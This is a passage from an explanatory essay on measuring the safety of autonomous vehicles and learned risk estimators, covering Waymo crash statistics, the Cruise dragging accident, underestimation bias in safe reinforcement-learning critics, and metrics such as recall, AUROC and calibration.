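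The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the dangers on the street. Fifty-nine pictures of the same child behind the same van provide little more evidence than one, so the reliability of the bound depends on the choice of test cases.

### Kalra and Paddock's mileage

The classic version of this argument for cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their best-known figure, given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is 275 million miles. A developer's cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.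 A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

For other targets, the distance rose to hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before a car goes on sale.

Their calculation uses accident-free driving as the only evidence and assumes that nothing changes while the miles accumulate. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the conclusion and specifies that both the system and the way people use it have to stay the same. A developer who changes the software partway through must either start counting again or give a reason why the earlier miles still apply.

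Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly driven that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They did so while carrying paying passengers rather than in tests before release.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo's record is the best available argument for judging a safety-critical system by its results. The record includes enough accidents to allow a comparison of accident rates.

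In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal government and the mileage from Waymo. For the human benchmark, they combined police-reported crashes with estimates of miles driven, restricted to the same vehicle types, road types and places. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

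The researchers also sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and those with an injury fell by 96% (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and Waymo did not do significantly worse on any type.

Other researchers have also found a reduction in crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), presents an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 Waymo crashes in driverless operation. Smart Cities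 Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%.

Both studies rely on company crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplies, so some errors could affect both. Insurance claims are a partly separate source. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

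Records of driving on real streets have an advantage over any component test because they cover dangers in the proportions in which they occur, including dangers no tester thought of, and they test the whole system, from the cameras to the brakes. A car whose risk estimator has an unimpressive miss rate could still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. A city that wants fewer injuries therefore has good reason to give the car's injury rate more weight than the estimator's miss rate.

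However, the record supports that claim only for particular places, severities and versions of the system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles is not enough to make a comparison valid, because the result also depends on the benchmark, the geography and the conditions in which the system is designed to drive.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varies widely by city. IIHS found that it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The cars also often drive empty, so a collision puts fewer people at risk of injury. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall,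 so the record offers no direct evidence about driving in snow.

The size of the advantage depends on which crashes researchers count, as well as where they count them. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco in its data to June 2026, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes when it counted all those that a person would report to the police. The two figures also cover different years. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

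There is less evidence about the more severe harms. Over its 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports about 180 injury crashes, where its benchmark predicts about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports about 3, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Both reductions are far too large to be due to chance, but the second is based on very few crashes, and Waymo's comparison does not list deaths separately. Even if nobody had died, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is no better than the human rate that Kalra and Paddock started from.

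The system also changed as it accumulated these miles. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, Waymo introduced its sixth-generation driver for large-scale driverless service in February 2026, with about 42% fewer sensors than the fifth. The peer-reviewed record ends a year earlier. Waymo's newer total of 271.3 million miles includes about 100 million from the first half of 2026, but it combines the generations. If the new version were somewhat worse at one rare task, the combined rate would hardly change.

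Waymo decides whether a release is "safe enough" beforehand, using a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses the crash record only afterwards, as a check.

None of these comparisons isolates a safety component. Waymo reports 7 crashes in which a pedestrian was injured, compared with the 93 predicted by its benchmark. An excellent pedestrian detector would help explain the difference, but so would a driving policy that slows down early near people.

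### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 but could not calculate a rate because it had no mileage for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file reports, which does not require mileage but also does not show how often a company's cars crash. Even if Cruise's overall crash rate was as good as Waymo's, its cars would still have had the fault that caused the injuries of 2 October 2023.

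After the accident, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical cause. Koopman (2024) bases his analysis on their reports, which Cruise published together, with parts of Exponent's redacted.

That evening a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent reported that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. The taxi then hit her and, according to Fortune (2024), stopped.

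The software then classified the collision as a side impact. Instead of making an emergency stop, the taxi began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was severely injured but survived. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent found behind the decision to drive on: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had struck her, and miscalculated the car's own position.

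In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, quotes the company's explanation that after some collisions, the Collision Detection Subsystem could make the car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. This could happen if a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to many minor collisions, since a stationary car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. The software therefore needed to identify the kind of collision, but it would have passed a test of collision detection alone. In the harm-rate formula, the error counts toward f, the share of correct alarms that end in harm anyway, not toward the miss rate.

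A crash rate would have been an even weaker test. The accident counted as one crash with an injury, as it would have if the taxi had stayed still after the impact instead of dragging the pedestrian. A measure of severity might reflect the difference, but only after someone had been hurt. A pedestrian lying in front of a car that has just hit her is so rare that even millions of miles of driving may not include a single example, but engineers can recreate the situation on a test track with a dummy as often as they like.

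However, component tests cover only the dangers that their designers imagined, and in this case the software did not handle one that arose on the street. That is a good reason to keep collecting overall records, provided that investigators examine individual accidents as closely as Exponent did rather than just adding them to a total.

The investigations are also limited as evidence. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, the firm expressly left the safety of Cruise's vehicles to people with engineering expertise. Regulators also had incomplete information at first. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident.

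Cruise told NHTSA that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the same accident. If so, the update passes one test case. One success is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The case was also not an independent trial, because the engineers wrote the update with the accident in mind.

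## Why learned risk estimators understate danger

Safety critics, the risk estimators that agents learn by trial and error, tend to underestimate the costs those agents incur. This happens partly because of how the critics learn, so it can occur even if the developers make no mistakes. Researchers have measured the gap and proposed several fixes, but a fix that lowers an agent's cost does not necessarily make its critic more accurate.

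### How a safety critic learns

Shithil and Liu's critic predicts a discounted probability of a violation. Many other critics predict a total cost. Let Q_C(s, a) be the critic's current estimate of the cost that the agent will incur if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. After each step, the training algorithm moves this estimate towards a target:

target = c + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

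Q_C(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_C(s, a) + α × target

Here c is the cost the agent just incurred, s′ is the state it reached, a′ is the action its policy chooses there, and γ is again the discount factor. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the delivery robot brushes against someone, at a cost of 1, and the critic predicts a further cost of 6 from the next state. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4. If the old estimate was 4 and α is 0.5, the new estimate is 5.2.

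Only the 1 in this calculation was observed. The 5.4 comes from the critic's own prediction, so an error in one estimate feeds into others. In practice the critic is a neural network that has to generalise from the states in its data to new ones, and its estimates always contain some error.

Many algorithms use the critic in a single objective, return − λ × (cost − d), where d is the cost limit and λ is a penalty weight that rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this objective makes errors about cost more harmful than errors about reward. A reward critic can be wrong about the value of every action and still help if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate also has to fall on the correct side of a fixed limit. If the true cost is 26, the limit 25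 and the estimate 24, an algorithm that relies on the estimate lowers λ when it should raise it, and the policy becomes riskier.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose the robot can pass a pedestrian on the left or on the right, and each action has a true cost of 10. The critic's estimate for each action is off by +2 or −2 with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. Each estimate is therefore correct on average.

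A policy that must reduce its cost picks the action with the lower estimate. The two estimates are equally likely to be 8 and 8, 8 and 12, 12 and 8, or 12 and 12. The lower one is 8 in three of these cases and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. With four such actions, the lowest estimate is 12 only if all four errors are positive, which happens one time in 16, so it averages 15/16 × 8 + 1/16 × 12 = 8.25.

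The general rule, for an estimate Q̂ with random errors, is

E[min over a of Q̂(s, a)] ≤ min over a of E[Q̂(s, a)]

If the limit is 9.5, neither action meets it, but the lower of the two estimates falls within it three times in four. With four actions, the lowest estimate falls within the limit 15 times in 16.

The size of the bias depends on how close the actions' costs are. If passing on the right had a cost of 10 and passing on the left had a cost of 20, errors of 2 could not change which action is chosen, so the estimate for the chosen action would still average 10.

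This critic's bias appears only in its estimates for the actions that the policy picks, so those are the estimates to compare with real outcomes. A tester who checked the critic on randomly chosen actions would find an average error of zero and miss the bias.

A real robot can vary its speed and direction continuously, so its policy cannot compare every possible action and choose the one with the lowest estimated cost. Instead, training nudges the policy towards actions with lower estimated costs, which has much the same effect. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts an argument from research on reward critics, which overestimate because training steers the policy towards actions with high estimated values. If the cost critic does not overestimate initially and the policy changes in sufficiently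 small steps, the critic will on average underestimate the updated policy's cost. Training pushes hardest towards low estimates when the agent is over its cost limit, which is also when an accurate estimate matters most.

### How repeated updates spread the error

Extending the example shows how the bias grows. Suppose every action costs 1 per step indefinitely and γ is 0.9. The true discounted cost is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for every action in every state.

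At first the critic is right on average. In the next state, the policy picks the lower of two estimates, which averages 9, so the target for the current state is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 instead of 10. If training replaces the old estimates with this target, and the network again adds errors of +2 or −2, the lower of the two new estimates averages 8.1. The next target is 1 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.29. Each round multiplies the average lower estimate by 0.9, so after ten rounds it falls from 9 to about 3.1, although the true cost is still 10.

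This is close to a worst case. Errors usually shrink as data accumulate, and a network's errors for similar actions tend to be similar, which makes the lowest estimate less likely to be far too low. Experience also corrects some underestimates, because the policy takes those actions and their actual costs enter the data. Overestimates spread less because, as Gao and colleagues note, the policy tends to avoid actions with high estimated costs. This avoidance also means that the agent gathers little evidence to correct the overestimates.

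So the agent often discovers an underestimate by incurring the cost, which on a pavement could mean a collision.

### Estimated and true cost in training

To measure a critic's error, researchers pause training, run the current policy many times and compare the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this with 100 episodes per measurement for SAC-Lag, an off-policy algorithm. Off-policy algorithms need fewer episodes than other algorithms because they reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy, but the critic has to estimate the cost of the current policy's actions from records of policies that behaved differently. On the two tasks that Wu and colleagues examined, SAC-Lag's critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

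Critics can also underestimate cost when they learn from the current policy's own trips instead of stored experience. Gao and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn this way, CPO and PID Lagrangian, using 1,000 episodes per measurement. CPO restricts how far the policy can change in each update and applies the cost limit to the update. PID Lagrangian adjusts λ according to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is growing. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments.

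Gao and colleagues also compared the algorithms' costs with a limit of 25. CPO exceeded it in CarGoal1, in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. PID Lagrangian exceeded it in HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot has to run without going too fast. In both cases the algorithm had a higher return than the repaired version, but Gao and colleagues caution against calling the algorithm better, because it exceeded the limit.

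Both papers plot the errors over training but give no summary numbers, so the direction of the bias is clearer than its typical size. The measurements also do not prove that underestimation caused the violations, since unstable penalty weights and risky exploration can increase violations too. Experiments that change the critic's estimates and measure the effect on the agent provide better evidence.

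### Repairs that raise the estimate

Gao and colleagues propose MICE, a method that stores states where the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent enters a new state, MICE compares it with the ten most similar stored states and adds an artificial cost, which is higher the more similar they are. It then compares the critic's estimates with costs from sampled trips, and gives the artificial cost more weight if the estimates are too low and less if they are too high.

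MICE reduced violations with similar or better returns. Gao and colleagues also compared its critic's estimates against 1,000 episodes, as they had for the other algorithms, and the error approached zero. This is good evidence that the repair works as intended on the tasks they tested.

It matters where the artificial cost is added. Replacing it with a constant reduced the agent's reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. MICE's formula shrinks the weight on the artificial cost during training so that the critic can settle on the true cost, but the correction would fade even if the critic's estimates were still too low.

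A simpler fix is to train two critics and use the higher of their estimates for each action. In the example with two actions of true cost 10, an action's estimate is then 8 only if both critics underestimate it, which happens a quarter of the time if their errors are independent. The lower of the two actions' estimates then averages 10.25, a slight overestimate. But if the two critics always make the same errors, the average remains 9. Gao and colleagues tested this fix on two tasks and found that it reduced the underestimation without eliminating it. They attribute the rest to the remaining correlation between the networks.

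Wu and colleagues use a larger group of critics, called an ensemble. The critics start from different random weights and learn from the same data. The algorithm then uses an upper confidence bound:

estimate = mean + k × standard deviation

If two critics give 8 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so with k = 0.5 the bound is 11. If both give 8, the bound is 8 for any k. The bound therefore protects against errors only where the critics disagree, and misses any error they share.

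Wu and colleagues measured how accurate this estimate was on two tasks. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot moves under a speed limit, the estimate was too high at first and gradually approached the true cost. In PointButton2, where a robot must press the right button while avoiding obstacles, the estimate was not too high early in training, because costs were rare and the critics had little to learn from. With k set to 0, the agent never learned to stay within the limit in PointButton2 or in the similar task CarButton1. A larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also limited the return.

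They also tried the method on a commercial advertising platform, where the policy sets bids and must meet each advertiser's target for return on investment. In the fourth week, the violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% for the next best method. This is a better outcome, but the violation rate does not measure how accurate the critics were on the platform.

Other critics predict a distribution of future costs instead of a single average, although the predicted distribution can also be wrong. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes COX-Q, an algorithm that builds on such critics. Each critic outputs quantiles, which are cost levels that the actual cost should stay below with given probabilities. COX-Q pools the quantiles from all its critics, sorts them and discards the lowest ones. If the pooled values are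 0, 0, 5, 10, 20 and 25, discarding the lowest two raises the mean from 10 to 15.

In navigation tasks with rare costs and rewards, discarding too many quantiles can hold back learning, so Li and colleagues kept all of them and used a cautious estimate weighted towards high costs. Their main results show the critic's error only for these tasks. For the others, they give only measures of behaviour such as return, cost and collisions. The critic in the navigation tasks underestimated costs early in training, when the agent exceeded its limit, and its error later approached zero. This supports pooling the quantiles, but it is not evidence about discarding the lowest ones.

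Their driving experiment shows how little we can learn about a critic from such measures. In 2,000 simulated overtaking tests, COX-Q had 99 collisions and Wu and colleagues' method had 186. Another method used the same type of critic as COX-Q but explored differently. It had 97 collisions and ran out of time in 887 tests, whereas COX-Q never ran out of time. Exploration alone can therefore make a large difference to the results. Li and colleagues also trained each method only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

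COX-Q uses its critics to set how far the agent may explore. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this control fails when the cost estimates are unreliable, especially early in training. They also caution that pooling may make the critics too similar in unfamiliar situations, where their disagreement would be most useful as a warning.

### When the estimate is too high

A developer can also deliberately train a critic to overestimate risk. The training objective of a conservative safety critic includes an extra term that raises the predicted risk of actions that appear rarely or never in the data. If this term raises the predictions too much or for too many actions, the critic also rates safe actions as risky, and the agent may stop doing its task.

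*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Uncertain Safety Critic to avoid this. The method applies the upward push mainly where the critic is uncertain, and doubles it where the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain cases, it also creates artificial training examples by averaging the costs of similar, better-known cases. This averaging could hide a small hazard whose neighbours are all safe.

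One study compared three critics' maps of predicted cost with the true map in CarGoal2, a driving task with 20 hazards. The error in the maps' slopes, which the policy uses to find the direction in which danger increases, was 0.58 for a plain safety critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic. The conservative critic was the best at separating hazardous areas from safe ones, with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the Uncertain Safety Critic and 0.09 for the plain one.

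Bethell and colleagues did measure accuracy, but these maps cover only one task, and the slopes do not depend on the overall level of predicted cost. A critic whose estimates were all too low by 5 would have the same slopes. They also found that the critic's errors tended to be larger where its uncertainty was higher, and they call the uncertainty well calibrated. But this finding does not show that the size of the uncertainty matches the size of the errors.

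After training, they ran each agent ten times. The table shows the results for two tasks in which a simulated car has to press the correct button, with a cost limit of 5.

| Method | CarButton1: cost | CarButton1: success | CarButton2: cost | CarButton2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety component | 71.4 | 90% | 31.3 | 100% |
| PID Lagrangian | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Plain safety critic | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
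| Conservative safety critic | 7.9 | 70% | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 | 100% |

On CarButton2, PID Lagrangian and the agent with the plain critic had a cost of zero but never completed the task. The agent with the conservative critic finished most runs, even though that critic should have been the most likely to stall it. Overestimated danger may have stalled the other two agents, but a very high λ could have the same effect even with an accurate critic. Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' maps only in CarGoal2, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

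The Uncertain Safety Critic's agent completed every run, but its average cost was about three times the limit on both button tasks. Even in CarGoal2, where its map had the most accurate slopes, the average cost was 20.3 against a limit of 5. Costs varied widely between runs, so ten runs give only a rough estimate.

In the three-page conference version of the paper, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) report the map errors and the average reward and cost during training, but not the success rates. In that version's results for CarButton2, the plain critic has the lowest cost, 4.04, which is within the limit. Its reward is also low, but readers can't tell from these results that the trained agent never completed the task.

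### Too few dangerous examples

Even without the bias from choosing low estimates, a critic can understate danger because it learns from examples of danger, and these are often rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 has a cost. Gao and colleagues train on batches of 64 steps, so if the steps are sampled at random, about 94% of batches will contain no cost. A network that predicted zero for every step's immediate cost would be right 99.9% of the time.

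Li and colleagues found that changing how the agent explored made little difference in their navigation tasks, and concluded that the main obstacle was the underestimation of rare costs. They suggest replaying the most informative experiences more often. This would train the critic on dangerous events more often, but it could also make danger appear more common than it is, unless the algorithm gives each repeated example less weight.

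The shortage gets worse as a policy improves, because the agent visits fewer dangerous states. The network can then forget what it learned about them, and the agent may return to a hazard it used to avoid. MICE's memory only partly addresses this, because it stores unsafe states from the previous version of the policy and so would no longer include a hazard that the agent has avoided for some time. For driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too costly, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets and correcting for the difference between those data and the agent's own driving.

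An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot correct its critic's errors by trying actions. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore train the cost critic to be pessimistic and keep the new policy close to the behaviour in the data. They prove a bound on how far the new policy's cost can exceed that of the recorded policy, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10,000, so the bound guarantees little unless the two policies are almost identical.

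### Records altered by interventions

A safety component also changes the data that later critics learn from. In Bethell and colleagues' algorithm, the critic estimates the cost of each action the policy proposes. If the estimate is above a tolerance, the algorithm adds random noise to the action to create variations, and executes the candidate with the lowest estimated cost. It then stores only the executed action, with the resulting reward and cost, even if the policy proposed a different one.

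Storing the executed action avoids the problem described earlier, in which the log pairs a dangerous proposal with a safe outcome. That mismatch can cause large errors. Suppose the delivery robot proposes 100 times to squeeze past a pedestrian, which would incur a penalty of 10 each time. A filter makes it brake 90 of those times, with no penalty. If the log pairs each proposal with the outcome, the average penalty is 1. A critic trained on this log would underestimate the penalty for squeezing past by a factor of ten, and if it later replaced the filter, it might let the robot squeeze past.

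Even correctly paired records omit the outcomes of actions the agent rejects. When the algorithm picks the lowest of several uncertain estimates, it is likely to pick an underestimate, as in the example with the two actions. The agent then executes that action, so its outcome enters the data. The critic gets no such check on the rejected action and may go on rating it as dangerous even if it was safe. Rejecting an action that was in fact dangerous also leaves the data with one fewer example of harm, which adds to the shortage.

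If the stored data omit the proposed action, an auditor also cannot tell how often the safety component intervened or what it prevented. Developers can fix this part of the problem by recording the proposed and executed actions, the critic's estimate for each, and whether the safety component intervened. The critic can then learn from the executed actions while the auditor examines the proposals. A tester still has to carry out the rejected actions somewhere safe, such as a simulator, to find out what harm they would have caused.

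## Testing a risk estimator on labelled cases

A risk estimator can understate danger, so its estimates need to be compared with evidence about which situations are dangerous. The simplest audit is to run the estimator on situations already labelled as dangerous or safe and count its errors. The robot does not have to move, and its return does not affect the result.

### Setting up the test

The tester first states a claim specific enough to test, naming a hazard, a time horizon and the operating conditions. For the delivery robot, the claim might be that the estimator raises an alarm before any action that would bring the robot into contact with a person within three seconds, on dry pavements in daylight, at up to 1.2 metres per second.

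Labelling is harder because each label has to describe what the robot's proposed action would have led to, even if the robot didn't take it. If the robot brakes after an alarm and touches nobody, the alarm may still have been right, and the tester may need a simulator to find out.

The tester also has to decide whether all misses count equally. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, argue that they should not. Their metric treats a missed object as safety-critical only if the car would come too close to it within roughly the time needed to brake. It then multiplies the perception system's score by a factor for the likely result of a collision: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. A single score makes systems easy to compare but hides how many people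 a system missed, so a tester should report the counts as well.

Next the tester collects cases that the estimator did not train on and that nobody used to choose its threshold. A frame recorded half a second after a training frame is hardly new. Whoever labels the cases should not see the estimator's scores. Finally, the tester runs the estimator with its threshold fixed, counts the errors and reports how much the results could vary by chance.

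### What to count

Suppose the delivery robot's test set contains 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are dangerous. The estimator raises 150 alarms, and 60 of them are right.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The miss rate is the remaining 40%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 60 out of 150, or 40%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions the estimator classifies correctly, (60 + 9,810) / 10,000, or 98.7%.

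An estimator that never raises an alarm gets 9,900 of these decisions right. Its accuracy is 99.0%, which is higher than the tested estimator's, even though it misses every case that needs an alarm.

The "no alarm" column gives another flattering figure. Only 40 of the 9,850 decisions that the estimator let through were dangerous, so its developer could truthfully say that 99.6% of them were safe, but that figure is high mainly because dangerous decisions are rare.

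Precision also depends on how common danger is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions were dangerous, and the estimator had the same recall and the same false-alarm rate on safe decisions, it would raise 600 correct alarms and about 82 false ones, so its precision would be 88% instead of 40%. Precision measured on a test set with many dangerous decisions is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot will stop needlessly on an ordinary street.

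The uncertainty in recall depends on the number of dangerous cases in the test set. If the estimator detects 60 of 100 dangerous cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 50% to 70%, and adding 10,000 safe decisions to the test set would not narrow it.

### Ranking is not probability

Precision and recall describe performance at one threshold. Ranking measures show whether dangerous cases tend to get higher scores than safe ones, whatever the threshold. One is the AUROC, which Luo and colleagues used to test FutureRisk. Another is average precision, which reflects how many false alarms come with the correct ones as the threshold falls. To calculate it, the tester sorts the cases from highest score to lowest, works out the precision at each dangerous case, and takes the mean.

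Suppose three of ten cases are dangerous and the estimator ranks them first, third and sixth. The precision at these ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the average precision is 0.72. The AUROC is 0.81, because a dangerous case outranks a safe one in 17 of the 21 possible pairs. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5 however rare the dangerous cases are, but their average precision in a large test set would roughly equal the share of dangerous cases. Average precision can therefore be compared only between tests with similar shares.

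Neither measure checks whether the stated probabilities are right. Consider two estimators, C and D, that score the same 1,000 decisions:

| Decisions | Would end in harm | Risk stated by C | Risk stated by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 3% |
| 900 | 9 | 1% | 0.1% |

Estimators C and D rank the decisions in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.85 and the same average precision. But C is calibrated, while D understates every risk by a factor of ten. If the robot brakes whenever the estimated risk is at least 10%, it brakes before 30 of the 39 harmful decisions with C and before none with D.

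The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of harm and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm), so lower is better. C scores 0.030 and D scores 0.037. An estimator that gave every decision the same 3.9% risk would also score 0.037. It would be calibrated, since 39 of the 1,000 decisions end in harm, but useless for deciding when to brake. Calibration and ranking therefore need separate checks.

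D's developers could easily repair it by multiplying its output by ten. But they would first have to measure its calibration, and they would see no reason to do that from a report that gave only its AUROC.

### A test on planned collisions

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data into a planned path. Most such planners do not estimate how likely the path is to cause a collision. Xiong and colleagues trained a small network, RiskMonitor, to estimate this from the planner's intermediate results. One version, RiskMonitor-T, takes as input the planner's internal representations of the plan and of other road users. Another, RiskMonitor-G, also takes the distances between the planned path and other road users' predicted paths.

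The test used real driving sequences from the nuScenes dataset that the monitors had not been trained on. A plan counted as a collision if it would bring the car within 1.0 metre of another road user in the next three seconds. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of plans counted as collisions, depending on the planner.

For comparison, the researchers tested five other ways of estimating the risk:

- an overlap rule, which checks whether the plan crosses the most likely predicted path of anyone nearby
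- a probability calculation (a Gaussian mixture model) over all the predicted paths
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off parts of the planner's network at random and measures how much the end of the plan moves
- a deep ensemble, in which five retrained versions of the planner vote using the overlap rule
- a simple network that reads only the representation of the plan

The table gives their results for the planner UniAD, in percent. The last three columns show the precision when the threshold is low enough to catch 30%, 50% or 70% of the collisions.

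| Method | AUROC | Average precision | At 30% recall | At 50% recall | At 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.0 | 11.6 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| Probability calculation | 76.0 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 |
| Overlap rule | 78.6 | 36.6 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| Plan-only network | 81.0 | 31.3 | 37.6 | 28.4 | 23.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 81.5 | 42.7 | 62.3 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| RiskMonitor-T | 82.4 | 36.0 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 23.9 |
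| RiskMonitor-G | 90.3 | 61.8 | 92.6 | 63.1 | 37.2 |

The overlap rule and the probability calculation have similar AUROCs, but the rule's average precision is twice as high. When the rule finds an overlap, it is usually right, but across the four planners in the study it finds one for only 45% to 61% of the collisions. It gives all other plans a score of zero. To catch more collisions, a tester has to pick plans at random from this large group, and precision drops sharply. Testers can see this limit by measuring precision at several levels of recall, but not from a single ranking score.

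The best monitor, RiskMonitor-G, raises nearly two false alarms for every correct one when set to catch 70% of UniAD's planned collisions.

Xiong and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes, because consecutive frames show nearly the same situation and so are not independent cases. They drew 150 scenes at random from the 150 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated every measure using all the frames in the drawn scenes. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For RiskMonitor-G's precision of 63.1% at 50% recall, the interval runs from 41% to 88%. Treating the roughly 300 flagged frames as independent would have given a far narrower interval, about 58% to 69%, that understated the uncertainty.

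Comparisons between monitors are more certain than these wide intervals suggest, because a scene that is hard for one monitor is often hard for another. The researchers calculated each difference on the same resampled scenes. RiskMonitor-G beat the overlap rule in average precision by 25.2 points on UniAD (9.5 to 36.5). On a planner called SparseDrive, it led by 7.1 points, which could have been due to chance (−0.9 to 14.9).

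Counting frames can also misrepresent what a passenger would experience, since one hazard may trigger several alarms in a row. When Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive frames into events and allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. Detecting 71% to 84% of them required allowing a false alarm every 30 seconds. A usable car might be allowed one false alarm an hour, but the test contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure performance at that rate.

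A second test, in a simulator built around dangerous scenarios, shows how the share of dangerous cases affects precision. In this test, 50.4% of UniAD's plans counted as collisions. RiskMonitor-G's precision at 50% recall rose to 95.0%, although its AUROC, at 87.2%, was slightly lower than on real driving.

Without a monitor, UniAD's collision rate in the simulator was 63.9%. It dropped to 23.7% when RiskMonitor-G's alarms triggered the brakes, and to 26.5% when RiskMonitor-T's did. In head-on scenarios, however, the collision rate was lower with RiskMonitor-T (43.6% against 55.6%), even though it was worse at ranking plans across the whole test.

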